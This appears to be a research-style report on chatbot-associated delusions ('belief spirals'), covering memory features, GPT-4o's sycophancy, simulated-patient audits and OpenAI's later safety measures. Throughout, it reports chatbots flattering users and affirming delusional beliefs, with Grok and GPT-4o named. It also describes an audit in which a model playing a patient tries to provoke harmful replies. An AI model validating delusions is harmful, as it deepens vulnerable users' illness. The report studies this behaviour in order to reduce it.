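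People who are becoming ill may also seek out chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites evidence that people in a first episode of psychosis often type their strange experiences into search engines, and suggests that chatbots can take the place of those search engines. If so, OpenAI would find signs of psychosis in people who came to ChatGPT because of their illness.

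Bergson and colleagues' figure, 0.013% of patients, agrees only slightly with OpenAI's, although they write that it "converges" with it. OpenAI's percentage is five times higher and covers one week of ordinary users, while theirs covers more than three years of psychiatric patients. The 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of those searched, which matches OpenAI's percentage, but that match means nothing either, because most of the 38 did not have delusions.

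### How vulnerability strengthens the other causes

Vulnerable people start at higher risk. Lost sleep and isolation also lead them to write more, which lengthens their threads. Models that get worse as delusional context accumulates, such as GPT-4o, then give them riskier replies.

Chatbot use may also worsen a user's existing risks or create new ones. The scoping review notes that a chatbot's constant availability may disturb sleep and encourage withdrawal from other people, both risk factors for psychosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and lists compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal among the changes that may come before a breakdown. A researcher who finds that a patient was sleepless and alone therefore has to ask when this started, because adjusting for sleep that the chatbot disrupted would hide some of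 the harm.

Users' disclosures also give the chatbot's memory riskier material to store. A man who is becoming psychotic may tell the chatbot about his dead brother, his medication and the signs he has noticed in number plates, and any of this may come back in later threads. Psychiatric News' *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* lists persistent memory among the ways companion chatbots can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. This is a clinical opinion, and the programme's summary offers no data to support it.

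Memory could also protect a vulnerable user. Morrin and colleagues propose "digital advance statements", in which a patient writes down, while well, how the chatbot should respond if signs of relapse appear. This would work only if the chatbot could still read the statement months later in a new thread, which requires either memory or standing instructions that the user has written.

### Simulated patients

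Researchers can compare kinds of user without putting patients at risk by having a model play the patient. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities: psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Claude played each combination of vulnerability and aim three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A second model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clear harm).

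The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy users with the same six aims received replies that were significantly less worrying. Risk also rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with psychosis or mania.

Part of that rise comes from the study's design. The simulated user was told to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Conversations in which the chatbot failed therefore tended to end on one of its worst replies. The researchers used the chatbots through the developer interface, without user-specific memory, so memory can't explain the rise or the differences between users.

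The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of how much depends on the user. In a balanced experiment like this one, multiplying each factor's test statistic by its degrees of freedom shows how much of the variation in scores it accounts for relative to the others. The result is 819 for the choice of chatbot and 423 for the user's vulnerability, so the chatbot accounted for about twice as much variation. Adding the user's aim and its interaction with vulnerability raises the user's total to 905, slightly more than the chatbot's. These proportions hold only for these nine chatbots and 30 types of user. Leaving out the worst chatbots, for example, would make the user look more important.

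The user's effect also depended on the model. Grok 4 had the highest average risk and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 varied more with the kind of user. Because Claude had also played the users and scored the replies, the team repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did best.

Weilnhammer and colleagues then intervened in conversations at the first seriously worrying reply. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one markedly improved the chatbot's reply. When they instead replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one, its later replies were also safer, by about 0.4 points over the next five turns, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. Both the user and the chatbot therefore influence the risk, and a company can reduce it without changing who uses its product.

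Vulnerability has a narrower meaning here than in a clinic. The chatbot has no information about the simulated user except the messages, so the experiment measures how disturbed messages affect the chatbot's replies. It can't measure whether a person with psychosis is more easily convinced by a given reply than a healthy person is, and that may be where vulnerability matters most. *SimAI* (2026) simulates vulnerable users with a different method but has the same limitation, and it warns that its results do not describe real patients.

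### Did any clinician record the thread or the memory setting?

None of these clinical studies appears to report whether a patient had memory turned on or how long the threads were. The Danish and American record searches relied on notes that seldom record more than which product the patient used. Pierre and colleagues read Ms. A's logs and named the model, but gave no message counts. Aquilina comes closest, with a log of thousands of messages over three months, but that could be one very long thread or hundreds of short ones.

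The studies now planned may not fill the gap. Morrin plans to search the anonymised records of South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust, for mentions of chatbots. The search should show which patients use them and how, but clinicians' notes are unlikely to give the chatbot's settings. UCSF plans to study chat logs with Stanford, and these could show conversation length but not necessarily what the product had stored about each person.

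Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about AI. The 2026 report on drug-induced mania suggests asking which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on work and relationships. It doesn't suggest asking about the chatbot's memory, which would take only a minute. The clinician could ask the patient to open the settings, note whether memory is on, and save a copy of what the chatbot has stored. It is best to do this on admission, because the product may rewrite its notes before anyone looks at them.

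## What happened when chatbots were changed but kept their memory?

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it removed only part of ChatGPT's sycophancy. A better test came on 7 August 2025, when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to agree less, but kept ChatGPT's memory. Belief spirals should then have become much rarer if sycophancy was their main cause, and stayed about as common if memory was.

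Even a steep fall in belief spirals would not rule out memory as a cause, because some spirals may need both memory and sycophancy. It would show only that memory can't sustain many spirals once the model agrees less readily.

### How much less sycophantic was GPT-5?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports what appears to be the same result as a score, which fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The percentages may be a loose paraphrase, because a score for how sycophantic replies are may differ from the share that are sycophantic. The result may also overstate the improvement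 if OpenAI graded the test with the same kind of score it used in training.

In early A/B tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. If OpenAI assigned users to the two models at random, as is usual in such tests, both groups had the same mix of memory settings. In that case, the difference must come from the model, so retraining without changing memory can remove most of the sycophancy that OpenAI could detect.

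Sycophancy fell slightly more for paying users, who had the fuller form of chat-history reference, than for free users. If memory sustained sycophancy in a retrained model, it should have fallen less for paying users. This is weak evidence, because the two groups differ in other ways and the measurements were preliminary. A comparison of users with memory on and off would have been much better, but OpenAI reported none.

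### Less sycophantic, but still poor with delusions

OpenAI later built a test from difficult conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 version of 15 August gave acceptable replies in 27.3% of cases, and that an update on 3 October raised this to 92.6%. For the update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and trained the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. The August model was already much less sycophantic by OpenAI's general measure, so that measure evidently missed a good deal of the validation that matters in a spiral.

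The August score exaggerates the problem, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two other measures of the October update, and the gains are smaller:

| Measure (mental health conversations) | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | Compliant replies rose from 27% to 92% |
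| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | 65% fewer non-compliant replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies | October GPT-5 with GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |

OpenAI produced all of these figures and assembled the network that the clinicians belonged to. The clinicians' estimate looks low beside the others. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the total reduction since GPT-4o would be about 74%, nearly twice what the clinicians found. The estimates can't be combined exactly, because the conversations and standards differed and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the size of the improvement is clearly uncertain.

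The estimate from real traffic is the most relevant to memory. It covers conversations with people who showed signs of trouble, and neither of OpenAI's October documents mentions a change to the memory feature, so replies apparently became much safer while memory stayed the same. But the estimate compares replies over time, without random assignment, so a change in who was writing to ChatGPT could explain part of the improvement.

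OpenAI's claim of more than 95% reliability in long conversations is based on cases it chose because they were likely to go wrong. But the claim appears under the heading of self-harm, beside a chart about requests for instructions, so it doesn't show that the models are as reliable when a delusion grows over hundreds of messages. The independent test with the invented user "Lee" did find that some newer models became safer with more context.

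### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI partly reversed the August change. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that the company brought GPT-4o back just over 24 hours after announcing its removal, and soon said it would make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". From then on, people could choose the more sycophantic model, and those in a spiral had a reason to do so. An AFP report in Daily Sabah describes a Canadian former prison officer named Millar, who came to believe he had found a single theory explaining the universe. He was mid-spiral when GPT-5 arrived, and he found a way to go back to the older model.

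OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. They were the users most attached to GPT-4o, and some of them may have been in spirals. A spiral that began between August and February can therefore count as evidence against GPT-5 only if we know the person was using GPT-5.

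Users who stayed in ChatGPT after GPT-4o was retired kept the chatbot's memory but lost the model. Some users tried to keep the model instead. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their efforts in the days before the deadline. GPT-4o stayed available through the developer interface, which does not include ChatGPT's memory, so anyone who rebuilt the chatbot that way had the old model without the memory feature, unless they copied their notes across. Comparing these users with those who stayed in ChatGPT would nearly separate the effects of the model from the effects of memory, but the people who rebuilt the chatbot were probably more attached to it from the start.

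### Did spirals become rarer?

No independent count can yet answer this question. The Human Line Project's support group had about 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and 300 by the time of the AFP report that spring. The Hustle's undated article *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts membership at about 400. These totals include friends and relatives, and people may join long after a crisis. Millar's spiral began in April 2025 and lasted about six months, so someone like him joining in May 2026 would add to the total without being a new case.

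Etienne Brisson, who founded the group, told AFP that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes. Most members had used ChatGPT, but he had recently seen more people spiral with Grok. If his impression is right, GPT-4o's sycophancy cannot explain every spiral. The rise in Grok cases fits the tests in which Grok endorsed delusions from the first message, but it could also reflect more people using Grok. His account doesn't give start dates for the new ChatGPT cases. OpenAI had also retired GPT-5.1 by 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a spiral that ran from autumn to spring could span several models.

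Hospital records are no more conclusive. The Danish data end in June 2025, before GPT-5. Bergson and colleagues searched records up to April 2026 but found only about one case a month after the release of GPT-4o. If the October update had halved that rate, the expected number of cases over the next six months would have fallen from about six to three. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

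OpenAI could update its 0.07% estimate each month by repeating the search behind it, but it appears not to have published a later figure. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (June 2026), Mills Rodrigo blamed the lack of knowledge partly on the "intentional opacity" of the large technology companies.

Meanwhile, chatbot memory was expanding. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi's notes on the GPT-5 launch, includes the remark "Memory getting better" and mentions that ChatGPT could now connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. In June 2026, OpenAI added a continually updated summary of past chats. Gemini and Claude also gained memory, though there is little public detail about how it developed. A decline in spirals after August 2025, while memory was expanding, would be hard to explain if memory were the main cause. If there was no decline, more memory may have cancelled out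 some of the benefit of better training.

### Memory that carries a warning

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced a use of memory intended to prevent harm. A request may appear risky only in light of an earlier conversation. For example, if a user asks how to find out where somebody parks, a model has no reason for caution unless it has also read a thread from days earlier in which he wrote that he wanted to hurt a former colleague.

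OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the remedy, called "safety summaries". A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then calm the exchange, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards help. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps these notes separate from general personalization and long-term memory.

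In the same update, OpenAI trained the model to recognize warning signs that build up within a single conversation. It reported these improvements in the rate of safe replies:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The summaries are relevant only to the second row, because within one thread the model can already read the earlier messages. Even the second row doesn't show the effect of the summaries alone, because OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context more carefully. OpenAI ran the tests internally, using simulated high-risk situations it had chosen to be difficult. It gave no starting rates, so "improved by 50%" could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

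The work on safety summaries covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. OpenAI names biology and cybersecurity as areas where it may try similar methods next. A summary for delusions would have to describe the belief without endorsing it. Suppose a user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. An ordinary memory might record that aircraft are targeting him, while a safety summary could record that he is frightened, has not slept and believes this is happening. The two notes would push the next reply in opposite directions, even though they describe the same conversation. If safety summaries work as reported, whether memory helps or harms depends heavily on what it stores and how the model has learned to use it.

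### What do the summaries cost?

A person who confides suicidal thoughts in one conversation may not want them to affect the next. Turning memory off may not prevent this, because OpenAI reserves the right to use earlier context for limited safety purposes regardless of the user's memory settings. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how long the company keeps summaries of that context or whether users can read, correct or delete them. People who learn about the summaries may also confide less, and someone who already believes he is under surveillance could take them as confirmation.

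Another drawback is that the summaries can contain errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Even with a good average, a minority could be seriously wrong. For instance, a summary could record a novelist's murder plot as violent intent, leading ChatGPT to respond too cautiously to harmless questions in later threads.

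Such mistakes are hard to avoid because real danger is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it acknowledged that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. With 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 4.5 million by mistake. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries, but that result is weak evidence about people with a false note on file.

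### What would each remedy show about the cause?

Each explanation for belief spirals suggests its own remedy, though a remedy can fail even if it targets a real cause.

| Remedy | Its success would point to | Its failure could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off | Text carried between threads | Users retold the story or stayed in one long thread |
| Starting new threads | Accumulated context | Memory brought the story back |
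| Break reminders | Lost sleep and long hours of use | Users ignored the reminders |
| Retraining the model | Sycophancy | The training reduced praise but not validation |
| Screening out people at risk | Vulnerability | The screening missed the people who later spiralled |

In several experiments, models agreed with users less when they received no stored notes, but nobody appears to have published a trial of turning memory off for people in spirals. One European case suggests that turning memory off has limits. AFP reports that Dennis Biesma, an IT worker in Amsterdam, grew close to a chatbot persona called Eva throughout the first half of 2025. Chat-history reference was unavailable in the Netherlands for most of that time, so switching it off could hardly have prevented his attachment, though saved memories may have contributed.

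The tests with Lee also suggest that starting a new thread would help far more with GPT-4o than with Grok, and only if memory did not restore the old conversation.

OpenAI mentioned its break reminders again in October 2025 but gave no figure for their effect. A break doesn't change the thread or the stored notes, so the model reads the same text when the user returns. If reminders prevented spirals, it would most likely be because people slept or talked to someone else. Millar was spending up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT, and a reminder would not have helped him much unless it changed that habit.

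The evidence is strongest for retraining, and some of it is independent. When researchers replayed parts of real spirals, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies far less often than GPT-4o. But these tests measure only replies, and better replies do not protect everyone. "Ms. A", the patient in California, relapsed while using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement.

Many people advocate screening and referral, but there are no outcome data for belief spirals. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose clinical, design and regulatory measures that "may help", and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports survey data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Those are the peak years for the onset of psychosis, so screening young users could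 reach many people at risk. It would have missed Millar and Biesma, who were both middle-aged, and Biesma also had no history of mental illness.

People referred for treatment may keep using the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in a programme for first-episode psychosis who improved little after six weeks of medication and came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. Biesma kept using ChatGPT during his first involuntary hospital stay and filed for divorce while there. He began to doubt his beliefs only during a second, longer stay. Even successful treatment would reveal little about the cause, because antipsychotic medication can relieve a delusion whatever set it off.

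OpenAI could test the first three remedies without making its product more dangerous. It could randomly assign some new accounts to have memory off by default, get a prompt to open a new thread after 50 messages, or get more frequent break reminders. The memory test would be safest on new accounts, because turning memory off during a spiral could alarm someone who believes the chatbot is alive. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, each group would need about 67,000 people to detect a remedy that halved that rate.
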